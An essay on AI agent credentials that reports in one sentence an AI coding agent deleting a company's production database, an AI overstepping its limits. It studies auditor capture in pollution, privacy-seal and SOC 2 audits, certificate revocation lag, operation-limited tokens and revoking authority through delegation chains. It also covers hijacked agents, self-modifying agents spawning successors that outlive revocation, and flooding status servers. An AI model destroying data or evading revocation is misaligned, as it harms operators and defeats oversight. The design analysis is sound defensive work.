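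The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- they paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit;
- they had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's;
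- in the second year, they tied the auditor's pay to how closely the two sets of readings matched.

Late in the second year, the colleges made the same visits to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. There, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures clustered just below it. Auditors working under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most.

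This is the best evidence available that capture responds to incentives, but it tested several changes together. The researchers could not say how much each one contributed, apart from some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the rechecks. If nobody rechecked, a plant could secretly pay its randomly assigned auditor. And an auditor whose fee does not cover the work will do it less thoroughly, no matter who assigned the job.

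They also warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors. Pollution is easier to check because a second team can measure the same pipe within days. A claim like "passed a security audit" depends more on judgment, so an honest auditor and an honest rechecker will disagree more often.

### The allegations against Delve

The recent case closest to agent credentials involves SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. The reports are voluntary, but large American companies commonly demand them from software suppliers. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that was supposed to make getting a report much faster. It prepared a client's documents and evidence, and a separate audit firm signed the report.

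In March 2026 an anonymous post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accused the company of faking much of this. The writer claimed to work for one of Delve's clients and to have compared notes with others after a publicly accessible spreadsheet exposed hundreds of clients' reports. According to the post, Delve offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. It also claims that two audit firms handled over 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months.

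IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an analysis of the leaked material that found nearly identical standard wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, including the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusion was identical in all 259 "Type II" reports, which cover how a company's controls worked over a period of time, and one sentence of it was missing the same word each time.

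Delve denies the accusations. It told customers and the press that it does not issue reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It also said that clients may choose their own auditor and that what the post calls fake evidence consists of standard templates. The founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and said their source was a malicious attacker rather than a whistleblower, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

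The identical wording does not settle whether the examinations took place, because auditors reuse text and a firm could carry out 259 separate examinations and paste the same paragraph under each. IANS also reports a more damaging allegation, that conclusions existed before the observation periods had ended. An auditor cannot honestly report how a control performed over a period that is not yet over. Proving this allegation would require the auditors' dated working papers as well as the finished reports.

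The claims against Delve are less well established than the amount of coverage suggests, and in May Fortune (2026) still described them as allegations. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, no longer lists it among its companies, and Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed that the two companies had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Several clients announced that they were moving to rivals.

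Whatever the truth about Delve, a company selling "get your agent certified" services could easily copy its arrangement, in which the client pays a platform and the platform introduces the auditor. An auditor that gets nearly all its work this way depends more on the platform than on any single client, as in the last row of the table above. Clients may not object. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them, and it chose Delve after negotiating the price down from $15,000 to $6,000.

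### Does reputation keep issuers honest?

One objection is that an issuer's business depends entirely on its reputation. If an auditor were caught approving bad agents, verifiers would stop trusting it and then its clients would leave, so a sensible firm would not take that risk for one fee. In the condition, this lost future business makes L very large even where the law imposes no fine.

TRUSTe's history counts against this. Edelman's criticism was public by 2006, and the FTC later alleged that the missed reviews continued until 2013. When the case became public, the FTC still described the seals as "pretty much everywhere you look on the web". Edelman suggests that a bad seal can last if some users learn slowly, because bad sites that join later benefit from the reputation of the good sites that joined early. TRUSTe's membership fits that pattern. In January 1998 it had 28 members, none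 of them untrustworthy by his measure, though he had to judge these early members by their later behaviour. By January 2006 it had 1,554 members, of which 3.4% were untrustworthy. Other users may never learn, and the seal is worth buying as long as there are enough of them.

In Gujarat, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator barely read them. The market for audits continued because the law required them, whether or not they were believable. Factories chose their own auditors, so auditors benefited from a reputation for leniency. Something similar could happen to agent credentials if a marketplace or an insurer requires one only as a formality.

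The Delve case is more favourable to the argument. Within weeks of the post, well-known clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow had announced that they were leaving, according to Inc., without waiting for a court ruling. But that happened only after someone left a spreadsheet open to the public and several clients compared their reports. A bad reputation can multiply the penalty once the facts are public, but it does very little to expose them. It is also a crude punishment, because a falsely accused issuer could lose its clients just as fast.

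Agents might weaken this discipline further. A human buyer may hear gossip about an auditor, but the hospital's software accepts every issuer on its trust list until a person removes it. Verifiers could partly compensate by pooling their incident records and repeating Edelman's comparison for each issuer. If agents certified by one auditor cause more incidents than similar agents with no credential, verifiers would have reason to doubt that auditor's certifications.

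### Rechecks, liability and oversight

Random rechecks raise the chance of detection, which is the weakest term in the condition. Suppose an independent tester repeats 20% of an auditor's work and notices half of the false approvals it rechecks. The chance of detection is then 10%, so a penalty of just over $100,000 is enough to deter a false approval worth $10,000 to the auditor. Agents may be easier to recheck than factories, since a tester can run a copy of the software without travelling.

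An agent can pass a test one day and fail it the next, so one failed recheck proves little about the auditor who approved it. The tester has to look for a pattern. If 5% of an honest auditor's approvals would fail a recheck by bad luck, we would expect about two failures in 40 rechecks. Eight failures in 40 would occur by luck less than once in a thousand times.

Assigning auditors at random removes their reason to please the supplier, but it requires someone with the power to assign them, and auditors who are roughly interchangeable. Auditors may be interchangeable for a routine test of whether an agent leaks payment details, but probably not for specialised work that only two or three firms can do.

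Making certifiers liable raises the penalty for careless certification. Edelman proposes that they pay for their worst mistakes if they fell short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, and BBBOnLine also disclaimed liability. A hospital could refuse to list any issuer with terms like these. But the issuer's assets or insurance limit what it can pay in damages, and somebody first has to trace the harm to the audit. Heavy liability would also make audits more expensive and could drive careful small firms out of the market.

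Accreditation, in which an outside body approves the issuers, has a disappointing record. Gujarat's auditors were all accredited, but the old system still produced false passes, and nobody repeated the auditors' work to check it. American accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports come under a peer review programme run by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, in which other accountants inspect a firm's work. A new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, as the security company Lema points out, so until then enrolment doesn't show that anyone has inspected the firm's work.

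The AICPA has been tightening its reviews. Under new guidance, reviewers should examine several SOC 2 jobs at firms that do many of them and look at how those firms use templates and platforms, according to CertPro's summary. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, told the Journal of Accountancy that some firms were "leaning too heavily" on such platforms. In a June article in *Boardroom*, Kelly (2026) was still urging company boards to question cheap "audit mills". The AICPA has also proposed new SOC 2 criteria, open for comment until 15 January 2027, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports. Better criteria can change what an auditor looks for, but the client would still choose and pay the auditor.

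Nobody yet does any of this for agent certifiers in general, though the AICPA is one candidate. In October it launched an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership brings an established profession into the field, but it also gives the AICPA an interest in how well the certification sells, which may make it slow to announce that the audits are poor. Any accreditor that depends on fees from the issuers it approves would have the same problem.

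A government could appoint an overseer with stronger powers. The United States did this for the auditors of public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, creating a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. The law still left companies paying their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed such auditors' incentives.

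Verifiers have the most direct interest in honest audits because they bear the losses, and they could start without waiting for a law. A marketplace could pool certification fees and assign the auditors itself. In an open environment, hospitals could share the cost of repeating some audits. If 20 hospitals each contributed $5,000 a year, they could repeat ten audits at $10,000 each. If their suppliers' agents undergo a total of 50 audits a year, that would match Gujarat's recheck rate of 20%. The auditors would have to agree to hand over their evidence, and the hospitals could penalize an auditor only by removing it from their trust lists, which an auditor with thousands of other customers might well accept.

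## How long does a credential keep working after it should have been withdrawn?

An honest auditor can leave a bad credential in circulation even if nobody has breached its systems. Suppose the supplier in the hospital example replaces the language model behind its agent, and the new model readily gives away payment details. The hospital can no longer rely on the old audit, so the auditor should revoke the credential. The revocation lag is the time between when the credential should stop working and when verifiers start refusing it.

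The auditor has to detect the change, decide to revoke, and publish the revocation. Even then, the hospital's software may be relying on a stored answer from an earlier status check, so the credential keeps working until the software fetches a new one. The best records of these delays come from certificate authorities, because browser makers require them to report their mistakes publicly.

### Detecting the problem and deciding to revoke

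HARICA, a Greek certificate authority that serves many European universities, had to revoke tens of thousands of website certificates in July 2026. According to its incident report (HARICA, 2026), it had promised in its written policy that certificates issued from 15 June would no longer contain an optional field. Chrome had demanded this change but then postponed its deadline to March 2027. HARICA's engineers followed the new date, and nobody corrected the policy. The certificates were safe to use, but they violated HARICA's own policy, and the industry requires issuers to revoke such certificates.

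| Part of the lag | What happened at HARICA | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | An outsider reported the mismatch on 15 July | 30 days |
| Deciding | HARICA approved a mass revocation, then gave customers time to replace their certificates | Under 3 hours, then nearly 5 days |
| Publishing | HARICA revoked 63,525 certificates | 17 minutes |
| Refreshing | Each verifier replaced its stored answers in its own time | Not recorded |

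Detection took about 86% of the recorded time. Chrome's team said that software comparing the certificates with HARICA's policy could have caught the fault on the first day. HARICA reviewed 13 similar incidents at nine certificate authorities and found that outsiders had reported six of them. In one, an error that the Slovak issuer Disig introduced into its policy in 2017 went undiscovered until July 2026.

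Agents may be harder to monitor than websites, because anyone can inspect a public website's certificate but only an agent's supplier knows when it has swapped the model. A supplier that tells the auditor about a swap may lose its credential. The auditor could require notice in the contract, but it would still need a way to detect unreported swaps.

Revoking a certificate is a difficult decision because it can take honest customers' services offline. Certificate authorities have 24 hours to revoke in the most serious cases. For a breach of the issuer's own policy, the limit is five calendar days, according to *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) from CESNET, the Czech academic network. Issuers sometimes miss these limits. In an incident unrelated to its 2026 breach, DigiCert (2024) planned to revoke within 24 hours, then extended the deadline to 120 hours after discussing the likely disruption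 with browser makers and others. SHECA (2025), a Chinese issuer, missed its deadline and postponed the remaining revocations by eight days. Microsoft reported that it had not revoked certificates affected by an error in its policy document, although the five days had passed.

A deadline also does little to shorten the time before the issuer accepts that there is a problem, which made up most of DigiCert's twelve-day delay in 2026. HARICA (2026) reports a second case, in which Chrome's team pointed out another possible conflict with its policy on 17 July and HARICA scheduled the revocation for 25 July, eight days later.

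That revocation was much larger, and it shows why issuers hesitate. It affected about 235,000 certificates, according to a letter from HARICA (2026) to its academic customers. Many customers replaced theirs by hand as soon as they heard, just as HARICA was preparing to replace them automatically, and the extra load forced it to add servers. Less than two days before the deadline, 71.36% of the affected domain names had new certificates. About 1,500 certificates could not be replaced automatically. Some customers had to replace certificates they had already replaced the week before, as Hochschule München (2026), a German university, told its staff. GWDG, a research computing centre, warned in *HARICA* (2026) that services still using the old certificates after 10:00 UTC on 25 July might become unavailable.

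SSL.com handled a larger revocation faster, revoking 1.7 million certificates within 24 hours in April 2026. It had to revoke them because a vendor's component had checked customers' control of their domains only from remote points on the internet, when the rules also require a check by the issuer itself. SSL.com reported in its *Compliance Update* (2026) that it had found no sign of compromise or incorrect validation. Wayne (2026), in *EJBCA*, a post to Mozilla's mailing list, called the operation a success for SSL.com's mass-revocation plan. All the affected certificates came from an automated system, which helped because customers' software could request new ones without waiting for a person. Mozilla also requires issuers to rehearse mass revocations. Let's Encrypt (2026) described its yearly exercise, in which staff invent a fault, revoke the supposedly affected certificates on a test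 system and signal customers' software to renew.

Nobody had stolen a key in the HARICA and SSL.com cases, so they show how fast issuers can act but not how much harm a delay does. HARICA could safely give its customers five days because the old certificates were still trustworthy. If a supplier's agent is leaking payment details, a five-day delay could let it leak more.

### Getting the news to verifiers

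The oldest way to publish a revocation is in a list. The auditor gives every credential a serial number and regularly publishes a signed list of the numbers it has revoked, with the date of the next list. The hospital's software downloads the list, checks the auditor's signature and looks for the supplier's number. It keeps the list until the next one is due. If it downloads a new list every 24 hours, a revocation takes up to a day to reach it, and 12 hours on average.

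Such a list grows with every revocation. If each entry takes 40 bytes, SSL.com's 1.7 million revocations would add 68 megabytes. Issuers can split their lists, but a verifier that deals with many issuers must still download a lot of data if it updates its copies often.

A live status query avoids the large download. The hospital's software sends the serial number to the auditor's server, which replies with a signed statement that the credential is good, revoked or unknown. The web's version is called the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Each answer has an expiry date, and software may reuse it until then, so the answer can be out of date.

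Live queries also reveal to the issuer who is dealing with whom. Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* gives this as the main reason for ending them. From each query, the issuer learns which website a visitor at a particular internet address is opening. Let's Encrypt did not keep this information, but a court or government could have compelled it to. Running the service also took considerable resources every year. Let's Encrypt switched it off on 6 August 2025 (*OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, 2025) and now publishes revocations only in lists, which it had added in 2022. The same trend led to HARICA's second mass revocation, because HARICA had stopped putting the address of its live status service in its certificates while its policy still required the address.

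The holder can remove the privacy problem by fetching the signed answer itself and presenting it with the credential, a method called stapling. The supplier's agent would ask the auditor for a fresh answer every hour, and the hospital would only need to check its signature and time. An attacker with a revoked credential would leave the answer out, so the hospital has to refuse any credential that comes without one. Let's Encrypt supported a certificate setting that required browsers to do the same, but few browsers adopted it, and popular web servers handled stapling badly enough to risk taking sites offline. Stapling would be easier to introduce in agent marketplaces because they could make it compulsory before anyone joins.

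Two newer formats, the W3C's Bitstring Status List and the Token Status List from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), make revocation lists much smaller. The issuer assigns each credential a position in a long row of bits and writes that position and the list's address into the credential. Every bit starts at 0. To revoke a credential, the issuer changes its bit to 1, then compresses, signs and publishes the whole row again. The verifier downloads the row, checks the signature, decompresses the row and reads the bit at the credential's position.

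The W3C format requires at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes before compression. A list for ten million credentials would need 1.25 megabytes at one bit each. The issuer can see that somebody fetched the list but not which credential they wanted to check. The IETF format can also use several bits per credential to record other states, such as a temporary suspension. Neither format shortens the lag by itself, because the verifier still works from a stored copy, but the lists are small enough to download a new one every few minutes.

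An issuer can also push revocation notices. The hospital subscribes, and when the auditor revokes a credential, its server immediately messages every subscriber. In good conditions this takes seconds. But the auditor has to know who relies on its credentials, and a subscriber that receives no messages can't tell whether its connection has failed or nothing has been revoked. Regular "no changes" messages solve the second problem, because the hospital can stop relying on the credentials when the messages stop.

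### When the verifier cannot get an answer

Sooner or later the auditor's server will be down when the hospital needs it. The hospital can accept the credential anyway or refuse it.

Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 credentials a day, can't reach the status server for 1% of them, and the auditor has revoked one in every 1,000 credentials that agents present. Refusing whenever the server doesn't answer would turn away about ten honest offers a day, while accepting would let a revoked credential through about once every 100 days, so accepting looks sensible on these figures.

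The calculation assumes that outages happen by chance, but an attacker may be able to cause one. On the web, someone who uses a stolen certificate to intercept a visitor's connection can usually also block the status query, so a browser that accepts certificates when it gets no answer is protected only against attackers who don't block the query. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* attributes this argument against live checks to Adam Langley, then a Google engineer, in discussing why browsers remained at risk after the Heartbleed flaw of 2014. Chrome instead received a list of the most important revocations through its own update system.

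The supplier's agent is in a weaker position than that attacker because it is not normally on the connection between the hospital and the auditor. But it could still flood the auditor's status server with traffic until the server stopped answering. If the hospital accepts credentials during outages, a supplier with a revoked credential has a reason to cause an outage. If every hospital refuses them, the same flood stops trade for all of the auditor's clients, and an extortionist might threaten such an attack to demand money.

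A better rule sets a maximum age for stored answers based on what is at stake. The hospital might accept a status list up to a day old for a routine glove order but require one from the last five minutes before changing a supplier's bank details. A short outage would then not affect most business. Several servers could also supply the status list, since a signed list is equally good from any of them.

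In *BVI*, Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026) treat "status unknown" as a separate result. Their prototype checks credentials for phone calls from organisations such as banks. If the phone cannot determine whether the issuer has revoked the caller's credential, it neither shows the call as verified nor treats the caller as a fraudster. The phone stores organisations' records only briefly and discards a record as soon as it detects a change. The team did not test how people would interpret the three kinds of result. A person who sees "unknown" can hang up and call the bank back, but purchasing software needs a rule written in advance, such as holding the order until an employee has looked at it.

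### Heartbleed and the move to shorter lifetimes

Heartbleed was a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key. Owners of vulnerable sites needed new keys and certificates, and had to get the old certificates revoked because anyone who had copied an old key could otherwise keep impersonating the site.

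*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* used the Heartbleed bug as a natural experiment in how well administrators manage certificates. Northeastern University's summary reports that even among Extended Validation certificates, whose owners generally had better habits, owners had not replaced 67% of the vulnerable ones and had not revoked 88% weeks after the announcement. A follow-up study in 2015, based on 74 scans of the internet, found that issuers had already revoked 8% of the certificates that websites were still presenting.

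These figures are over a decade old, and automation has changed a lot since then, as SSL.com's quick work in April shows. But revocation still works only if the owner reports the problem, the issuer publishes the revocation and the verifier checks for it, whereas a verifier needs only a correct clock to enforce an expiry date.

One of the main arguments in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which shortened the maximum lifetime of website certificates, was that status services are unreliable, whereas expiry dates are "incredibly reliable". Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the ballot, none voted against and five abstained. All four participating browser makers also voted for it. The maximum was 398 days until March 2026, when it fell to 200. According to the schedule reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and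 47 in March 2029.

If a key leaks at a random point in a certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate, the thief can use the key for half the maximum lifetime on average. That was 199 days under the old limit and will be about 23 days under the final one.

Expiry also doesn't fix a problem that carries over into the next certificate. HARICA's fault went unnoticed for 30 days. If its certificates had lasted only an hour, its systems would have renewed them more than 700 times with the same fault. The ballot therefore also cuts how long an issuer may reuse an earlier check of a domain name, from 398 days to 10. An issuer can easily repeat a domain check every ten days, but repeating a security audit that often would be impractical.

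An auditor could do a full audit once a year and have its server issue a new credential every hour, stating that the audit still stands. To withdraw its approval, it would stop issuing them. This would take little computing power. Hourly credentials for a million agents require about 278 signatures a second. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, reports that creating a simple signed token took 0.086 milliseconds in Python on a laptop. At that speed, 278 signatures would take about 2% of one processor's time. The main drawbacks are that the auditor must keep a signing key online, where an intruder may be able to misuse it, and that a failure lasting more than an hour leaves every client without a valid credential.

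### How much an agent can do in the meantime

An hour of revocation lag matters more when the holder is fast. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives an upper limit for the damage:

D ≤ r × T

Here D is the number of operations the agent carries out after the issuer revokes its credential, r is the agent's rate of operations, and T is the time left before the credential expires. In the last minute before a credential expires, a person making one request a second can make 60 requests, an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000, and a large automated system making 10,000 a second can make 600,000.

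If the verifier also checks revocation status, T is the longest it might go without learning of the revocation. Suppose the hospital places one order a day with the supplier, whose credential has 180 days left. Without status checks, it could place 180 orders after the revocation, but with a status list never more than a day old, it would place at most one. Another easy defence, which needs no help from the issuer, is for the hospital to reduce r by limiting how many requests it accepts from any one agent.

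Parakhin used a simulation to compare four ways of ending an agent's access, with time divided into equal steps called ticks. In the main scenario, an agent that synchronises sales records performs 100 operations per tick, and the issuer revokes its credential at the start.

| How the agent loses access | Calculation | Unauthorised operations |
|---|---|---|
| The credential expires after 60 ticks | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
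| The system checks status on use, at intervals of 23 ticks | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| The issuer sends an immediate notice, which takes 5 ticks to arrive | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| The credential allows 50 operations | 50 | 50 |

Every simulated result matched its prediction exactly, and all ten runs were identical. This is unsurprising because the agent worked at a constant speed and the program followed the same rules as the formulas. The match confirms Parakhin's arithmetic, but it is not evidence of how real agents, networks and issuers behave. The comparison is also slightly uneven because it assumes a network delay of one tick for status checks and five ticks for notices. With five ticks for both, status checks would permit 2,800 operations, but the ranking would stay the same.

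The ranking changes in Parakhin's other scenarios. In a simulated bank, ten slower agents pass authority down a chain, and the issuer revokes it at tick 100. Immediate notices allowed the fewest unauthorised operations, 14.9 on average, compared with 29.9 for expiry, 32.3 for the operation limit and 35.3 for status checks. The limit was 60 operations per credential, and agents that acted about once every two ticks took a long time to reach it, while the credentials had only 20 ticks left before they expired.

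In the last scenario, agents suddenly speed up and a monitoring system revokes their access automatically. Status checks then work better than immediate notices, allowing 10.8 operations rather than 108. Parakhin accepts that no method is best in every case but considers the operation limit a reliable fallback.

### Credentials that run out after a number of operations

An operation limit caps the damage without anyone having to know the agent's speed. At 100 operations per tick, an expiry time of half a tick would also have limited the damage to 50 operations. But if the agent unexpectedly became ten times faster, the half-tick credential would allow 500 operations, while the operation-limited one would still allow 50.

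For slow agents, a time limit is stricter than an operation limit, because a credential good for 50 operations might stay usable for months. An issuer can set both limits. The agent can then carry out no more than the smaller of n and r × T operations, where n is the number of operations allowed, r is the agent's rate of operations and T is the time limit.

Parakhin's limit applies separately to each capability (each thing the agent has permission to do). An agent with 20 capabilities and a limit of 50 operations on each could carry out 1,000 unauthorised operations without exceeding any limit.

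Someone also has to count the operations. In the simulation, the agent tracks how many it has left and asks for a new credential when it reaches zero, but a hijacked agent couldn't be trusted to count honestly, so in practice the verifier has to do it. If ten hospitals accept the same credential and each keeps its own count, the supplier's agent gets 500 operations instead of 50. A shared counter would restore the limit, but every hospital would then depend on a central server for each operation, which brings back the privacy and availability problems of live status queries.

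Renewal also slows the agent down. Parakhin puts the overhead of a 50-operation limit at 2%, since one operation in 50 requires a trip to the issuer, but this figure excludes the time each trip takes. The agent in the main scenario uses up its 50 operations in half a tick. If it then waits a full tick for the issuer's reply, it completes 50 operations every 1.5 ticks, a third of its normal speed. It could request the next credential early or receive a larger allowance, but either would let it perform more operations after a revocation.

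The larger weakness of any such limit is that some operations do far more harm than others. Parakhin mentions an AI coding agent that deleted a company's production database, which can take a single command. An attacker who knows that only 50 operations remain will choose the most valuable ones, a problem Parakhin leaves open. Operation limits are therefore useful for many small, similar actions, such as reading customer records one at a time. Before an action that is hard or impossible to undo, the verifier should request the credential's current status, however many operations remain.

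Parakhin concludes that agents performing more than about ten operations a second should not hold credentials limited only by time. None of the simulations tested that threshold, and it can't be right for every use, because at ten operations a second a credential that lasts five seconds allows at most 50 operations, the same as a credential limited to 50 operations.

### Tokens that last less than an hour

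Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol relies almost entirely on short token lifetimes. Its tokens give an agent permission to use particular tools, and Prakash prefers to let them expire in under an hour instead of building a system to revoke them. In the paper's worked example, the token lasts 30 minutes. An agent's operator may publish the address of a revocation list, but neither reference implementation enforces checking it. Prakash leaves full revocation to a later version.

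The rate-times-lifetime formula shows what this choice permits. Prakash found that one agent took an average of 2.75 seconds to delegate a task to another when a language model did the reasoning for both. An agent that took this long over every operation would be slower than many people at a keyboard, but an agent can also write a short program that makes requests without further reasoning, and then the higher rates apply.

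| Agent's rate | Operations in 30 minutes | Operations in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One every 2.75 seconds | About 650 | About 1,300 |
| One a second | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 100 a second | 180,000 | 360,000 |

These figures are for the worst case, where the token needs to be withdrawn just after it is issued. If that happens at a random moment during its lifetime, the average is half as much. Parallel copies of the agent using the same token would multiply the figures.

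The tokens can also carry a spending limit, but the verifier does not add up what the agent has spent. It only checks that the stated amount is not negative, and Prakash leaves the running total to the software that operates the agents. Unless that software keeps the total, an agent with a 50-cent limit could spend 50 cents repeatedly until its token expired.

The formula can also be used to choose a token's lifetime. If a tool's owner can tolerate 100 unauthorised operations, an agent that takes 2.75 seconds per operation could hold a token for about four and a half minutes. If the agent performs 100 operations a second, the token would have to expire after one second, which is too short to be practical over most networks. The owner would then do better to limit the agent's rate, count its operations or check its status before each important one.

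## Does revoking an agent's credential stop what it has already set in motion?

Revoking a credential can stop only those operations that still require someone to check its status. This matters most for credentials that give an agent authority, such as permission to place orders, because the agent may already have used that authority to start work that continues without it.

Suppose the hospital authorises its own purchasing agent to buy supplies. On Friday the agent orders gloves for dispatch on Monday, authorises a freight company's agent to arrange delivery, and signs in to a warehouse's booking system, which gives the purchasing agent a separate token. On Saturday the hospital discovers that an attacker has hijacked the agent. It revokes the agent's credential, and within a minute every verifier refuses that credential.

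On Monday the supplier dispatches the gloves anyway, because it accepted the order on Friday and does not check the credential again. The freight agent books a lorry with its own credential. The attacker can still reserve warehouse space, because the warehouse checked the hospital's credential only at sign-in.

### Who should lose authority?

The hospital, the purchasing agent and the freight agent form a delegation chain, a sequence of grants in which a person or organisation authorises an agent, which authorises further agents. Two chains can share an agent. Suppose the hospital also has a pharmacy agent, and both the purchasing agent and the pharmacy agent have authorised the freight agent to book deliveries. The freight agent has authorised a customs agent to file import papers. When the hospital withdraws a grant, which agents should lose authority depends on how the grants combine.

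| Grant withdrawn | Who loses authority if any one valid path is enough | Who loses authority if all grants are required |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent to freight agent | Nobody | Freight and customs agents |
| Hospital to purchasing agent | Purchasing agent | Purchasing, freight and customs agents |
| Both grants to the freight agent | Freight and customs agents | Freight and customs agents |

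The any-one rule suits departments that use the freight agent independently, because the pharmacy's deliveries should not stop when purchasing has a problem. The all-required rule suits joint approval. If purchasing and finance must both authorise a payment, it should not go ahead with only one approval.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, work out the correct result for the any-one rule:

agents that lose authority = R(G) − R(G − e)

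Here G is the whole graph of grants, e is the withdrawn grant, and R is the set of agents that the hospital's authority can reach. Software lists the agents that this authority can reach with the grant in place, then lists those it can reach without the grant, and revokes any agent missing from the second list.

Simpler methods can revoke too many agents or too few. Revoking the freight agent and every agent below it would cut off agents that the pharmacy still needs. Revoking only the agents in one organisation's records could miss the customs agent if another company runs it, even when that agent's only authority came through the withdrawn grant.

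When several grants are withdrawn at once, software that checks each one separately can miss agents it should revoke. If both of the freight agent's grants are withdrawn, each check finds that the other grant still authorises the agent, so the software revokes nobody. It has to remove both grants before looking for paths. In simulations on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that combining the results of separate checks missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

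They proved that their formula identifies exactly the agents whose authority depended entirely on the withdrawn grant, and that a verifier can confirm the result from signed evidence without contacting a central server. For each agent that loses authority, the evidence must include a complete signed list of the grants that agent had accepted. Otherwise a dishonest issuer could leave out the pharmacy's grant and make the freight agent appear to have lost its authority. The proof covers only the grants and revocations the verifier has received and assumes that operators do not sign contradictory lists.

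The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, 20 times each, in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, some agent had more than one parent. They replayed withdrawals on the recorded grants. In all 320 cases where a shared agent had another parent, VERA kept it authorised, while revoking everything below the withdrawn grant removed its authority. The perfect score is unsurprising, because the formula also defined the right answer and many cases were repeats. The researchers did not revoke authority from a running agent, so the test shows that VERA can read a real framework's delegations but does not measure how quickly it would stop anything.

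Shared agents seem to be common. Of 47 workflow graphs extracted from 28 third-party LangGraph applications, 31 contained an agent or step with several parents, although a link in a workflow is not necessarily a grant of authority. VERA does not cover the all-required rule or grants with different limits. For example, if purchasing allowed the freight agent $10,000 per delivery and the pharmacy allowed $1,000, the agent should stay authorised after purchasing withdraws, but only up to $1,000 per delivery.

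### Delegations the issuer never saw

VERA needs a record of the grants, and that record may not exist. Some token formats let an agent make a more restricted copy of its own token for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. This is quick and works during an outage, but the issuer has no record of the copy, so it cannot put the copy on a status list or warn anyone who might accept it.

A verifier could check the status of every token from which the copy was derived. But this requires the network connection that offline delegation was meant to avoid, and the copy has to identify those earlier tokens. The OpenID Foundation group told NIST that existing token formats do not represent such histories cleanly. After a request has passed through several agents, the final service may be able to identify only the last one.

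A whitepaper by the same group, announced in the OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), calls revocation in these systems a "critical, and largely unsolved" problem. It says that when a user revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear way to pass the revocation immediately down a chain of tokens created offline. According to the whitepaper, the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security notices between organisations, shows some promise, as do limits on the number of operations. In its advice to NIST, the group recommended that most agents' tokens expire within minutes. Its members had seen companies store agent tokens that lasted four months.

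*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers agents that create modified successors of themselves. One successor may be offline when the issuer revokes the original agent, and a successor of that successor may later present a stored grant that still looks valid. Zhu and Wang propose that the software guarding an action check the agent's whole ancestry against current revocations in the same step that commits the action, and refuse the action if it cannot get current information.

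They proved that this closes the gap if every protected action passes through such a check and the ancestry records are complete. Their prototype made all 32 planned decisions correctly in two logical set-ups. It did so again when connected to two public systems for self-modifying agents, using one modified agent or code change from each. These tests confirm that the software follows its rules, but they are too few to show how it would handle a large population of agents. The remedy also loses much of the convenience of offline delegation, because the guard needs up-to-date records.

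### When a gateway has not heard the news

Large deployments often place gateways between agents and their tools. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the permissions, so a revocation has to reach all of them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its progress into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a signed notice.
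3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent and returns a signed receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect at any gateway during a fixed observation period.

Liu and colleagues proved that a monitor limited to the first four stages cannot reliably determine whether a revocation worked, although a dashboard might reasonably display "revoked" after any of them. They describe two cases with identical records through the fourth stage. In one, every gateway then refuses the agent. In the other, the message from the receiver to one gateway is lost, and the agent's next call succeeds. Because the records are identical, the monitor must report the same result in both cases.

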